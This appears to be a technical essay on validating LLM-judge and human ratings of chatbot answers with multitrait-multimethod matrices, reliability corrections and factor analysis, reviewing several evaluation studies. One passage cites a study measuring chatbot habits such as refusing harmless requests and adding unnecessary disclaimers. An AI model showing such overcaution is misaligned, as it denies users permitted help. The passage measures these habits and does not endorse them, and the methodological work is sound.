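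Campbell and Fiske estimate how much of a same-method correlation comes from the method by subtracting the correlation between the same two qualities across methods. For empathy and accuracy, the cross-method correlations are 0.42 and 0.35, which average 0.385. The correlation within people's marks is only 0.015 above that average, while the correlation within the judge's scores is 0.415 above it. For accuracy and completeness, the excess in people's marks is 0.135. That could be halo, or the rating form may define the two qualities too loosely, as HelpSteer2's did by putting correctness and completeness on one scale.

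Campbell and Fiske meant the matrix to guide the next round of work. The developer should probably discard the judge's scores and have it assess one quality per request. She should also rewrite the definitions of accuracy and completeness, and have a pharmacist check a sample of the answers. If the pharmacist agrees with the judge much more than with the panel, the panel is the main reason the correlation for accuracy is only 0.48.

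Passing the tests shows only that a quality is distinct from the others in the matrix. The human ratings of empathy are distinct from those of accuracy and completeness, but they could still measure politeness. Campbell and Fiske recommend including some traits that ought to be unrelated, which makes the results easier to interpret.

### Correcting for unreliable scores

Random error lowers correlations, so two methods may disagree only because one of them is noisy. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. For accuracy, this gives

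$$\frac{0.48}{\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.90}} = \frac{0.48}{0.82} = 0.58$$

This is an estimate of how well people and the judge would agree about accuracy if neither set of scores contained random error.

Accuracy's lead is still tiny after the correction, because every correlation between people and the judge is divided by the same 0.82, which also raises the rival correlation from 0.47 to 0.57. Within each method, the correlation between accuracy and completeness rises too, from 0.60 to 0.80 for people's marks and from 0.90 to 1.00 for the judge's scores. After allowing for noise, the judge's accuracy scores are therefore indistinguishable from its completeness scores.

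The answer also depends on how the developer measured reliability. If she sends an LLM judge the same request twice, she measures only its random variation, so a judge that misreads the rubric in the same way each time will look perfectly reliable. If she compares the averages of two different panels of people, each rater's personal habits count as error too. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, even though the formula treats them alike.

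The formula also assumes that the errors in the two sets of scores are independent, which is doubtful when one person gives both scores. For HelpSteer2's correctness and helpfulness scores, whose errors overlap, the formula gives a correlation of 1.02, above the maximum possible value of 1.

### The heterotrait-monotrait ratio

The heterotrait-monotrait ratio (HTMT) summarizes the comparison between two qualities in one number. It divides the average correlation between measures of different qualities by the typical correlation between measures of the same quality. A value near 1 means the measures do not separate the two qualities. Researchers commonly use cut-offs of 0.85 or 0.90.

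For empathy and accuracy, four correlations link a measure of one to a measure of the other, and they average 0.4925. The same-quality correlations are 0.55 and 0.48, and the ratio uses their geometric mean:

$$\text{HTMT} = \frac{(0.40 + 0.80 + 0.42 + 0.35)/4}{\sqrt{0.55 \times 0.48}} = \frac{0.4925}{0.514} = 0.96$$

By this figure, empathy and accuracy are nearly the same thing. But two of the four correlations in the numerator, 0.40 and 0.80, compare scores from the same method, while both correlations in the denominator compare different methods. The judge's halo therefore raises the top of the fraction and leaves the bottom alone. Without the same-method correlations, the numerator is 0.385 and the ratio is 0.75, which is under either cut-off. Here are both versions for all three pairs of qualities:

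| Pair | With same-method correlations | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy and accuracy | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Empathy and completeness | 1.04 | 0.82 |
| Accuracy and completeness | 1.31 | 1.00 |

The ratio without same-method correlations is the better guide to whether the qualities are distinct. It estimates how strongly they are related after removing random error and each method's own halo, so 0.75 suggests that empathetic answers in this sample really tend to be accurate. This estimate assumes that the two methods share no halo. Random error needs no separate correction because it lowers the top and bottom of the fraction by about the same proportion.

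However, a reassuring ratio of 0.75 is not evidence that the judge separates empathy from accuracy, because the judge's own scores for the two still correlate at 0.80. Readers of a published HTMT should check which correlations went into it and whether the authors plan to use both sets of scores or only one.

### Splitting scores into quality and method

The tests don't measure how much of the variation in scores comes from the qualities and how much from the methods. Schmitt and Stults, in *Methodology Review*, describe a simple way to estimate this from three average correlations. In one of their examples, five raters judged employees on four aspects of performance. The correlation between different aspects marked by different raters averaged 0.29, so 29% of the variation came from a general factor, with some employees getting better marks from everyone on everything. When the same rater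 marked different aspects, the average was 0.52, and the extra 23% is halo. When different raters marked the same aspect, it was 0.42, and the extra 13% reflects the separate aspects. The remaining 35% is error and more complicated interactions.

In the invented matrix, the general factor accounts for 42% of the variation, the methods for 24%, the separate qualities for 7% and everything else for 27%. The same subtraction gives about 5% for people alone and 42% for the judge alone, a large difference that the overall 24% doesn't show. Schmitt and Stults consider the most serious practical limitation of the approach to be that it describes the matrix as a whole and can't pick out a bad measure.

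The meaning of the general factor is also unclear. One researcher treated it as halo and statistically removed employees' overall ratings from their marks on six aspects of performance. The average correlation between supervisors' marks fell from 0.62 to 0.12, but discriminant validity did not improve overall. Schmitt and Stults object that this procedure assumes no employee is truly better overall than another. A developer who subtracted an overall preference score from her accuracy and empathy ratings would be assuming the same about chatbots.

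Confirmatory factor models give a separate estimate for every combination of quality and method. The researcher specifies in advance that each score depends on one factor for its quality, one for its method, and some error:

$$\text{score}_{qm} = \lambda_{qm}\,Q_q + \gamma_{qm}\,M_m + e_{qm}$$

Here $Q_q$ is the quality, such as accuracy, and $M_m$ is the method's general tendency, such as the judge scoring some answers high on everything. The loadings $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ measure how much the score depends on each. If all the variables are standardised and the quality and method factors are unrelated, the squared loadings are the shares of the score's variation due to the quality and the method. One set of values reproduces the correlations between people and the judge to within 0.02. Under these values, empathy accounts for 42% of the variation in the judge's empathy scores, the judge's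 general tendency for 48% and error for 10%. Researchers can also use the model to estimate how strongly the qualities are related, and can test whether it fits the data.

But those percentages aren't the only ones possible. With three qualities and two methods, the full model has 22 unknowns: six loadings on qualities, six loadings on methods, six error variances, three correlations between qualities and one between methods. The six sets of scores give only 21 variances and covariances, so the equations can't have a unique solution. With a third method, there would be 33 unknowns and 45 variances and covariances.

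Even that may not be enough to separate the qualities from the methods. Suppose every loading is the same. The covariance between two different scores is then a term for their qualities plus a term for their methods. Adding 0.1 to every quality term and subtracting 0.1 from every method term leaves all the covariances unchanged, so we can't tell from the data whether the qualities or the methods are closely related. Real loadings are never exactly equal, but when they are similar, small chance variations in the data can change the estimates a lot.

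Marsh and colleagues report that estimation often fails to converge, or converges on an impossible solution, such as one with a negative error variance. This happens even with data simulated from the model itself. More stable versions of the model assume that the methods are unrelated, drop one of the method factors, or replace the method factors with correlated errors. Each version restricts what the researcher can learn about the methods, and experts disagree about which to use.

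Marsh and colleagues propose returning to Campbell and Fiske's tests but using better correlations. The researcher measures every combination of quality and method with several questions, ideally at least three, then fits a simpler factor model with one factor for each combination and no separate factors for methods. This model rarely has trouble converging, and the correlations between its factors are already corrected for random error. The researcher then tests each of Campbell and Fiske's comparisons as a difference between averages, with a standard error.

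For the medical answers, the developer might replace the single empathy rating with three questions asking whether the answer recognises the patient's worry, whether it responds to that worry, and whether the patient would feel understood. Three questions for each quality, answered by people and by the judge, make 18 sets of scores. These give 171 variances and covariances from which to estimate the model's 51 unknowns. If people and the judge answer identically worded questions, the shared wording may itself create some agreement. Marsh and colleagues allowed for this by letting the errors on parallel questions correlate, which substantially improved the model's fit to their data.

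The data came from 18,047 schoolchildren in four countries and covered achievement and four kinds of motivation in each of five subjects. The school subjects take the place of methods. Measures of the same trait in different subjects correlated at 0.43 on average. This was 0.28 higher than the average for different traits in different subjects, but only 0.04 higher than the average for different traits in the same subject. The 0.04 difference is small, though statistically clear with so many pupils, and there was no such difference in mathematics.

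They also argue that researchers shouldn't assume the second dimension of the matrix is a nuisance. An interest in physics, for example, is as real as an interest in general. Similarly, with chatbots, a tendency to score longer answers higher is a bias if the developer wants to measure accuracy, but useful information if she wants to measure verbosity.

The proposal doesn't remove halo. If the judge scores an answer high on all nine questions because of its tone, the factors for the three qualities will still be highly correlated. But the developer can see that correlation without random error distorting it, and can put a margin of error on each comparison. The correlations in the invented matrix would need the same treatment before anyone acted on a lead of 0.01.

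### Studies that apply the tests to language models

Researchers have begun to use these tests on language models, mostly to check whether a model has stable traits. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that play a particular user. It measures six personality traits in three ways: a questionnaire in which the simulated user describes herself, multiple-choice scenarios with fixed scores, and open-ended answers scored by an LLM judge.

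In the main dataset, the models played 75 well-known characters and public figures. Five ways of describing each persona, four models, six traits and three pairs of methods gave 360 tests. The correlation between two methods' scores for the same trait was significantly above zero in 99% of the tests. It was higher than the correlations between different traits measured by different methods in 79%, and higher than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method in 71%. All three conditions held in 68% of the tests. In two datasets of personas drawn from ordinary chatbot conversations, all three held in 75% and 63%.

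Pass rates varied widely between traits. Respectfulness and emotional volatility passed every test. In the main dataset, creative imagination passed only 33% of the tests against other traits measured by the other method, and 18% of those against other traits measured by the same method. An average pass rate can therefore hide a quality that has not been successfully measured.

All three measurements also came from the same model playing the same persona, so some of the agreement may reflect that model's tendencies. Zhang and colleagues checked this against personality ratings from an online community. When the models were given only raw dialogue, their behaviour correlated at 0.65 to 0.78 with their own self-descriptions but at 0.47 to 0.55 with the community's ratings. The community's ratings are rough, which would explain part of the gap. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat their measure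 as a check of internal consistency and do not claim that the simulations resemble real people.

Contreras found much less agreement. He wrote 300 questions about typical chatbot habits, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unnecessary disclaimers, and asked 25 models each question 30 times. The answers formed five traits with excellent internal reliability (at least 0.93). He then collected 2,500 of the same models' responses to everyday prompts. Three LLM judges from different companies rated every response on the five traits, and 151 people rated a sample of 300.

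Across the five traits, the human ratings and the judges' ratings had an average correlation of 0.51. The models' self-descriptions correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09 on average, with an interval of −0.07 to 0.18. Two kinds of self-description, direct statements and multiple-choice scenarios about the same habits, also failed to agree, with an average correlation of −0.07. Highly reliable scores can thus fail the most basic test of validity. The contrast with the simulated personas may arise because those models were given a description of the persona, which could guide all three kinds of answer.

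For responsiveness, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the LLM judges' ratings but only 0.18 with the human ratings. A researcher who used only the LLM judges would have concluded that the self-descriptions were fairly accurate. The difference between the two correlations has a p-value of 0.04, but this comes from a single test on 25 models, with no correction for testing several traits, so the result needs to be replicated. Unreliability in the human ratings explains only a small part of the gap, since correcting for it raises the 0.18 to 0.26.

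Unreliability matters a great deal in another of Contreras's comparisons. The judges' verbosity ratings correlated at 0.87 with the number of words in the responses, compared with 0.44 for the human ratings. Contreras takes this as a sign that the judges rely more on length. But each model's average human verbosity rating had a reliability of only 0.31, partly because people rated far fewer responses. Correcting for this by dividing 0.44 by the square root of 0.31 gives 0.79, which is close to the judges' figure, so people may rely on length nearly as much as the judges do.

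Correcting a correlation doesn't strengthen the evidence for it, though. Verbosity was the only trait where self-descriptions seemed to match human ratings, with a correlation of 0.40 that rises to 0.71 after correction. But the interval around the original 0.40 runs from −0.18 to 0.70, and the correction widens that interval as it raises the estimate.

Both studies measure the traits of models or personas, not the quality of individual responses. A judge could rank 25 chatbots correctly for responsiveness and still be unable to separate accuracy from completeness in a single answer. A matrix described as multitrait-multimethod also may not contain correlations. *Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) presents an "MTMM matrix" that sorts nine evaluation metrics by the trait they concern and the way the prompt is varied, and its cells contain only the names of metrics.

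### A dataset with the right form

The study of mental-health chatbots in *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) comes much closer to what a developer needs. It used 1,000 conversations with ten responses to each, one from a person and nine from language models. Three experts with psychiatric training and four LLM judges scored the responses from 1 to 5 on seven attributes: guidance, informativeness, relevance, safety, empathy, helpfulness and understanding.

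Seven attributes and five methods (the experts and each of the four judges) make 35 sets of scores and 595 correlations. Of these, 70 compare the same attribute across methods, 105 compare different attributes within a method, and 420 compare different attributes across methods. These data allow all of Campbell and Fiske's tests. Two of the judges, GPT-4o and o4-mini, are OpenAI models, so their agreement with each other should count for less than either one's agreement with the experts.

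Badawi and colleagues compared the judges with the experts one attribute at a time. They averaged the scores for each chatbot and measured agreement with a coefficient that is unaffected by any constant difference between the judge's scores and the experts'. Depending on the judge, the coefficient was 0.85 to 0.95 for guidance, 0.84 to 0.91 for empathy and 0.26 to 0.69 for safety. The empathy estimates are uncertain because each rests on only nine averages. For example, GPT-4o's value of 0.84 has an interval of 0.33 to 0.89.

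The low figures for safety may be due more to the responses than to the judges. The experts' safety marks averaged about 4.7 out of 5, and o4-mini's averaged 4.97, so its scores could hardly distinguish one chatbot from another. This coefficient falls when one set of scores varies less than the other, even if both rank the chatbots in the same order. Campbell and Fiske warned about this problem of restricted range, and a developer could address it by adding some unsafe responses.

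Agreement on each attribute is evidence of convergent validity, but it doesn't show that the attributes are distinct. The experts' published averages suggest that some aren't. For each of the nine language models, the average marks for relevance and understanding differ by at most 0.02 points, and their correlation across models is above 0.99. Yet Badawi and colleagues classify relevance as cognitive and understanding as emotional. The averages for guidance and empathy are less closely correlated, at 0.84.

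Nine averages aren't enough to show whether relevance and understanding are separate attributes. Experts may distinguish them in individual responses even if the differences cancel out over 1,000 conversations. The experts may also be right that the better chatbots are better at both. The full matrix across all 10,000 responses would help to separate these possibilities. If the experts' marks for relevance correlated as strongly with the judges' scores for understanding as with the judges' scores for relevance, there would be little reason to keep both attributes.

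None of these studies reports a full matrix for the preference data used to train a reward model. HelpSteer2 already contains human marks for five attributes of each response, so a developer could build the matrix just by having an LLM judge score the same responses, one attribute at a time. The five sets of human marks and five sets of judge scores would give 45 correlations. Verbosity would be a useful check because it is almost unrelated to helpfulness in the human marks. A strong correlation between the two in the judge's scores would be a clear sign that the judge is rewarding length.

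## Using factor analysis to count the qualities raters tell apart

Factor analysis estimates how many distinct qualities lie behind 45 correlations, which nobody can tell just by looking at them. It assumes that scores rise and fall together because they depend on a smaller number of unobserved variables, called factors. When scores with several different names behave as if they all depended on one factor, researchers call it factor collapse.

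### From correlations to loadings

In the simplest version, each standardised score depends on a single factor:

$$\text{score}_i = \lambda_i F + e_i$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the score's loading on the factor $F$, and the remainder $e_i$ contains random error and anything specific to that score. If the remainders are unrelated, the correlation between two scores is the product of their loadings, so a developer can estimate the loadings from the correlations.

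In the invented matrix, people's marks for empathy had a correlation of 0.40 with their marks for accuracy and 0.42 with those for completeness, while accuracy and completeness had a correlation of 0.60. The loading for empathy is therefore

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.40 \times 0.42}{0.60}} = 0.53$$

The same calculation gives loadings of 0.76 for accuracy and 0.79 for completeness. Squaring a loading gives the share of the score's variation that the factor explains. For human raters, that share is 28% for empathy, 57% for accuracy and 63% for completeness. For the LLM judge, the shares are 73%, 88% and 92%. A single factor therefore explains most of the variation in all three of the judge's scores, but little of the variation in people's empathy scores.

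Three loadings can reproduce these three correlations exactly, so the model's fit doesn't test whether one factor is the right number.

### Deciding how many factors to keep

Exploratory factor analysis lets every score depend on every factor and looks for the number of factors that the data need. It usually begins with the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. The first eigenvalue measures how much of the total variation a single weighted sum of the scores can capture. The next one measures how much a second, unrelated sum can add, and so on. Together they add up to the number of scores, which is three here:

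| Scores from | First eigenvalue | Second | Third | Share captured by the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.95 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 65% |
| LLM judge | 2.68 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 89% |

Three unrelated scores would give a share of 33%, so 65% is less impressive than it sounds. With three scores, the first eigenvalue is roughly 1 plus twice the average correlation. The average correlation was 0.47 for people and 0.84 for the judge, which gives eigenvalues of about 1.94 and 2.68. The eigenvalues therefore add almost nothing to what the developer already knew from the correlations.

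A common rule keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, because such a factor captures more variation than a single score does. Another method is to plot the eigenvalues and look for the point where they level off. Parallel analysis keeps only the factors whose eigenvalues exceed those from random data of the same size.

All of these methods can miss closely related qualities. Suppose a developer asks three questions about each of three qualities. Answers have a correlation of 0.7 when the questions are about the same quality and 0.5 when they are about different ones. The nine eigenvalues are 5.4, 0.9, 0.9 and six of 0.3, so the rule of keeping factors with eigenvalues above 1 keeps only one of the three factors. If the correlation between different qualities were 0.3, the first three eigenvalues would be 4.2, 1.5 and 1.5, and the rule would keep all three factors.

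### Rotation

When there are two or more factors, many sets of loadings fit the data equally well. For example, a question about warmth might have loadings of 0.7 on one factor and 0.4 on another, while a question about accuracy has loadings of 0.7 and −0.4. We might call these factors "generally good" and "warm rather than accurate". Turning the axes by 45 degrees changes the loadings to 0.78 and 0.21 for the warmth question, and 0.21 and 0.78 for the accuracy question. We might now call the factors "warm" and "accurate". Both versions give the two questions a correlation of 0.33, so we can't use the data to choose between them.

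Researchers usually choose the rotation that gives each question one large loading and several small ones, because this makes the factors easiest to name. Varimax rotation keeps the factors uncorrelated, while promax allows them to correlate. Varimax can hide a strong general factor by spreading it across the others, so researchers looking for halo need the eigenvalues from before the rotation. With promax, the correlations between the factors matter as much as the loadings.

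### Testing a stated number of factors

The confirmatory models that separate qualities from methods can also test whether a stated number of factors fits the ratings. If each of the nine questions belongs to one of three factors, the model has 21 unknowns to estimate from 45 variances and covariances, so it can fail to fit the data.

This test finds the three qualities that the eigenvalue rule missed. A three-factor model reproduces the example exactly and estimates the correlation between any two qualities as 0.5/0.7, or 0.71. A one-factor model predicts a correlation of about 0.55 for every pair of questions, which is 0.15 too low for pairs about the same quality and 0.05 too high for pairs about different qualities. With 300 responses, a correlation of this size has a standard error of about 0.04, so the one-factor model would clearly fail.

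Researchers summarise such errors with a chi-squared test or with indices such as the root mean square error of approximation, which adjusts for the number of unknowns. But a good fit is not enough to justify separate scores, because in a large sample a two-factor model can fit significantly better than a one-factor model even if the two factors correlate at 0.95.

Factor analysis sometimes produces impossible estimates. In a Heywood case, the factors explain more than 100% of a question's variation, which leaves a negative variance for the error. The cause may be too many factors, too few, a small sample or a problem with the question itself. An estimated correlation above 1 between two factors usually means that questions about different qualities correlate at least as strongly as questions about the same quality. If the correlations are 0.81 for questions about different qualities and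 0.80 for questions about the same quality, the estimated correlation between the factors is 0.81/0.80, or about 1.01. The heterotrait-monotrait ratio can exceed 1 for the same reason.

### Whether people distinguish four qualities in chatbots

Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, found a correlation of this kind while designing HUMAINE, their large study of preferences between chatbots. In a pilot, 514 people chosen to represent the US population each completed six everyday tasks, such as planning a week's meals or following up a job application, using a different language model for each task. They then rated the experience on 30 metrics, including usefulness, tone, accuracy, flexibility and transparency.

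Four eigenvalues were above 1. The team tried three, four and five factors with promax rotation, and found Heywood cases with three and five. They also ran a confirmatory analysis of five dimensions they had expected: task effectiveness, communication quality, reasoning and understanding, adaptiveness, and trust and safety. Some of the estimated correlations between these factors were above 1, including 1.006 between task effectiveness and reasoning.

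The team settled on four dimensions and reported Cronbach's alpha for each. Alpha measures internal consistency, and it rises with both the number of questions and the average correlation between them. The last column works backwards from alpha to that average, on the assumption that the questions were standardised:

| Dimension | Questions | Alpha | Implied average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
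| Core task performance and reasoning | 8 | 0.969 | 0.80 |
| Interaction fluidity and adaptiveness | 6 | 0.960 | 0.80 |
| Communication style and presentation | 6 | 0.893 | 0.58 |
| Trust, ethics and safety | 8 | 0.925 | 0.61 |

Alpha is calculated within one dimension at a time, so these high alphas can't show that the four dimensions are separate, although Petrova and colleagues say they validate the dimensions. If every question about core performance also had a correlation of 0.80 with every question about fluidity, both alphas would be unchanged, and pooling all 14 questions would raise alpha to 0.98. A set of questions can also have a high alpha even when it measures more than one thing. For example, if eight questions about warmth and eight about accuracy had correlations of 0.6 within each set and none between the sets, alpha for all 16 would be 0.86.

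The paper reports neither the correlations between the four dimensions nor the fit of a four-factor model, which would be the relevant evidence. Its interpretation of the pilot suggests three groups, because it describes task effectiveness, reasoning and adaptiveness as one closely related construct and trust as somewhat more distinct. Yet adaptiveness is a separate dimension in the final list. The correlations may also be too high because some raters mark everything generously. Subtracting each rater's average mark before the analysis would remove that effect, but the paper doesn't report doing this.

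The main study offers a different kind of evidence. A total of 23,404 people in the US and UK compared pairs drawn from 28 models. Each participant chose a topic and sent every message to both models at once, for at least three turns. She then picked a winner or declared a tie on each of the four dimensions and overall. The proportion of ties varied greatly:

| Judgment | Ties |
|---|---|
| Trust, ethics and safety | 65% |
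| Core task performance and reasoning | 32–39%, depending on age |
| Communication style and presentation | 17–20%, depending on age |
| Overall winner | 10% |

Participants evidently didn't just copy their overall choice into every row, but the tie rates could still come from a single general impression. Someone might name an overall winner when she slightly prefers one model, but name a winner on trust only when she strongly prefers it. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may have been equally safe, or that ordinary conversations seldom give people a reason to judge safety. In a conversation about recipes, for example, a tie on trust may mean "not applicable".

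The rankings are better evidence that people separate some qualities. Grok 3 came second on core performance but eighth on both communication and fluidity. Magistral Medium came second on fluidity, seventh on core performance and twelfth on trust. A single factor can't explain these differences in opposite directions, although chance may account for part of them. The paper doesn't test the differences between dimensions, and many of the lower-ranked models were too close overall to rank.

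There is reasonable evidence that people distinguish how well a model does a task from how it handles the conversation, but the case for exactly four dimensions is weak. Because each participant judged every dimension and the data are public, a researcher could test the four-factor structure directly on the choices.

### Five criteria and four LLM judges

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, report a more severe collapse among LLM judges. They studied Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user queries in which a judge compares each model's answer with a fixed baseline model's. In a single response, each of four judges scored the comparison for correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. Although the judges were instructed not to mix the criteria, most of the rank correlations between criteria, averaged over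 the four judges, were above 0.93.

Feuer and colleagues don't state whether they correlated scores from single comparisons or each model's average scores over the 500 queries. If they used single comparisons, the judges barely distinguished correctness from style in any answer. If they used averages, the result means only that models with more correct answers also tended to have better style.

Model averages seem more likely, given how the team describes its other statistics. The team calculates alpha by treating the queries as the questions in a test, so the models are the things being measured. Rank correlations are also a natural choice for comparing leaderboards. This is only an inference, which someone would need to check against the team's released code and data.

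The distinction matters because averaging can turn a modest correlation into a very high one. Suppose that 10% of the variation in each criterion lies between models and 90% lies between different answers from the same model. Between models, correctness and style have a correlation of 0.95, because strong models are better at both. Within a model, the correlation is 0.35. For single answers, the overall correlation is

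$$0.10 \times 0.95 + 0.90 \times 0.35 = 0.41$$

Averaging over 500 answers divides the variation within models by 500 but leaves the variation between models as it was:

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.95 + \frac{0.90}{500} \times 0.35}{0.10 + \frac{0.90}{500}} = 0.94$$

The same judge's scores can therefore give a correlation of 0.41 or 0.94. The relevant figure for a leaderboard is 0.94, which means a separate style ranking would add little. A reward model's developer needs the 0.41 figure because the model scores single answers.

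The choice of models also affects the correlations. The set behind the 0.93 figure ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4. A model that can hardly write a coherent sentence will score badly on nearly everything, which raises the correlations between averages. A set of equally strong models would probably give lower correlations.

The alphas of about 0.90 or more for correctness, completeness and style are also weaker evidence than they look, because with 500 queries, an average correlation of 0.02 between queries is enough for an alpha of 0.91.

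### Verdicts that the criteria don't explain

Feuer and colleagues also tested whether each judge's overall verdict followed from its scores on the five criteria. This analysis did use single comparisons. They regressed the verdict on the five scores, then added squares and products of the scores in case the judge combined them in a more complicated way. These are the shares of variation in the verdict that remained unexplained:

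| LLM judge | Without reasoning before the answer | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26% | |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45% | |
| QwQ-32B | 60–61% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 87–91% | 71% |

The team treats the unexplained variation as a failure to follow the rubric, but the prompt told the judge to decide how much each criterion should matter for each task. Because the regression uses the same weights for every query, a judge that followed this instruction perfectly would still leave some variation unexplained.

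Suppose a judge decides half the comparisons entirely on correctness and the other half entirely on style. The regression will miss 50% of the variation in its verdicts if the two criteria are unrelated, 30% if their correlation is 0.41, and only 3.5% if it is 0.93, because it then hardly matters which criterion the judge uses. If the criteria were that similar in single answers, changing weights could not explain the figures in the table, and the judges must have departed from their own scores. But sensible changes of weight might account for much of the gap if the criteria were similar only in model averages.

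Even then, 87–91% is hard to explain by weighting alone. Some of it may come from output the software couldn't read. When DeepSeek-R1-32B didn't reason first, the software failed to extract about 13% or 17% of its scores, depending on the set of models, and recorded those cases as "no preference".

Feuer and colleagues also had judges score correctness, conciseness and style in separate requests. The scores changed a great deal, but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same, so they conclude that scoring everything at once did not cause the problems. This conclusion doesn't follow for factor collapse, because separate requests could lower the correlation between correctness and style scores for individual answers without changing the ranking.

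### Halo or answers that are good in every way

Even a correctly measured general factor could come from halo or from a real link between the qualities. A correlation of 0.40 between marks for empathy and accuracy gives the same loadings and eigenvalues whichever one caused it, so factor analysis of marks from a single method can't show which one it was.

*LLM Judges as Raters* tried to remove the part of the correlation between marks that comes from real differences in essay quality. The study estimated each essay's overall quality, subtracted what that quality predicted from every mark, and correlated what was left. In the pre-registered comparison, the average remaining correlation was 0.116 higher for LLM judges than for humans, just over the required 0.10.

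But the judges had marked Portuguese essays and the human markers English ones. The later analysis calibrated 11 judges together with two human markers of the same English essays, and the result reversed. On both sets of essays, the median judge had a lower leftover correlation than either human marker.

The humans' own figures may have risen in the joint calibration partly for an arithmetic reason. The analysis estimates an essay's standard from the marks themselves, so it counts some of each marker's general impression as real quality. If the markers' impressions are independent and vary equally, it counts half of that variation as quality when there are two markers, but only a thirteenth when there are 13, so more of the variation appears as halo. The figures may also have risen because the human markers agreed with each other about essays that the judges viewed differently.

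More direct evidence comes from an experiment in the same study, in which six of the judges scored each trait in a separate request. The median leftover correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16. The essays hadn't changed, so scoring the traits together must have produced part of the correlation. Halo is the obvious explanation, but separate requests also make the random errors in the scores independent, which would lower the correlation even without halo.

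Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *APM*, found that an LLM judge gave credit for personalisation that could not have been present. They asked it to rate how well answers suited a user whose profile they had drawn at random. Neither of the two models that wrote the answers had any information about the user. The larger model still scored 4.87 out of 10 for personalisation and the smaller one 3.41, while their scores for general quality were 8.06 and 4.98. The better model's usual style may have happened to suit more of the profiles, but the simplest explanation is that the judge's overall opinion of an answer influenced its personalisation rating.

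### How the choice of responses changes the factors

Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows how much such statistics depend on the responses. He built 210 short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten claims, so he knew which claims each answer contained. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged whether each claim was present. On the 180 answers with complete verdicts, it misjudged 4.7% of the claims.

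Zhu calculated the Kuder-Richardson coefficient, the version of alpha for yes-or-no questions. It was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct verdicts. A judge that made no mistakes would therefore have got almost the same value, so 0.52 is not evidence that the judge was unreliable. In simulations with the judge's error rate held constant, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 when the answers were similar in quality to 0.68 when their quality varied widely.

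The judge's mistakes also tended to cluster in the same answers. If they had been scattered at random, the coefficient would have averaged 0.47. Clustering raised it because a judge that wrongly accepts several claims in one answer looks more consistent. Halo has the same effect, so it can raise the alphas that researchers report as evidence of quality. Zhu points out that comparing several judges on one benchmark, as Feuer and colleagues did, keeps the responses constant, but that the judge with the highest alpha may still not be the most accurate.

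The correlations between qualities depend on the range of responses for the same reason. To address this, Zhu calculates each statistic on correct answers as well as on the judge's verdicts, and a developer can do the same for factor analysis. For example, experts who carefully check a set of answers might find a correlation of 0.6 between accuracy and completeness, while the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.9. The difference needs an explanation, but the two qualities may really have a correlation of 0.6 in those answers.

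The number of components depends on the questions as well as the responses. Spohn and colleagues also had an LLM judge score 10,000 chatbot responses on 112 features of style, such as "casual", "elaborate" and "persuasive". They dropped 24 features on which nearly all responses scored alike. Parallel analysis of the rest found 12 components, which together explained 62% of the variation. An answer can be casual or formal without being better or worse, so a general impression of quality probably affects these scores less. This doesn't rule out halo, since Spohn and colleagues report only the sizes of the components after varimax rotation. A longer list with several near-synonyms will also produce more components than a list of five criteria.

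What to do about a general factor depends on its cause. If the cause is a halo effect, the developer needs better judgments, for instance from different raters for each quality. If the qualities really go together in the responses, better raters won't help, and she needs responses that are strong in one quality and weak in another. Controlled pairs, which differ in only one quality, can show which problem she has.

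### Factor models for comparisons

Ordinary factor analysis needs a score for each quality, but many developers have only choices. If people choose a winner on each of several criteria, as in HUMAINE, a researcher can estimate the correlations between the criteria. She assumes that each choice reflects a continuous difference between the two responses, and uses the pattern of choices to estimate how the differences on two criteria correlate. This estimate is called a tetrachoric correlation. Suppose the first and second response in each pair win equally often on accuracy and equally often on warmth, and the same response wins on both in 75% of pairs. Coding the choices as 0 and 1 gives a correlation of 0.5, while the tetrachoric correlation is 0.71. The researcher can then run a factor analysis on the tetrachoric correlations.

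Factor analysis needs several variables to correlate, and one overall choice per pair provides only one. Thurstone's model for comparisons suggests two ways to get more information.

One way to count the qualities is to use the differences between raters. In Thurstone's model, each response has a value that varies from rater to rater, and each rater chooses the response with the higher value. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), a review, explains that the general version of the model has too many unknowns, so a later version uses factors to describe how the values vary together. The factors are the raters' tastes, and a response's loadings describe how much it appeals to each taste. If people who pick one warm response also tend to pick other warm responses, a factor for warmth will appear.

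To use factor analysis, the developer has to know which rater made each choice, and many raters have to judge the same responses. Most preference datasets have few judgments of each pair, and every new pair adds two more responses with unknown loadings. The method also finds only qualities that raters value differently. If all raters cared equally about accuracy, the analysis would not find an accuracy factor, even if accuracy strongly influenced their choices.

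The other way is to ask raters to compare qualities within one response. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares (2011), in *Item Response Modeling of Forced-Choice Questionnaires*, developed the mathematics for personality tests in which people choose which of several statements describes them best. In a test of chatbots, a rater might have to decide whether response A is better described by "it recognises the patient's worry" or "its medical advice is correct". If the response's warmth is $\eta_a$ and its accuracy is $\eta_b$, the chance that she picks the statement about worry is

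$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{-\gamma + \lambda_i\,\eta_a - \lambda_k\,\eta_b}{\sqrt{\psi_i^2 + \psi_k^2}}\right)$$

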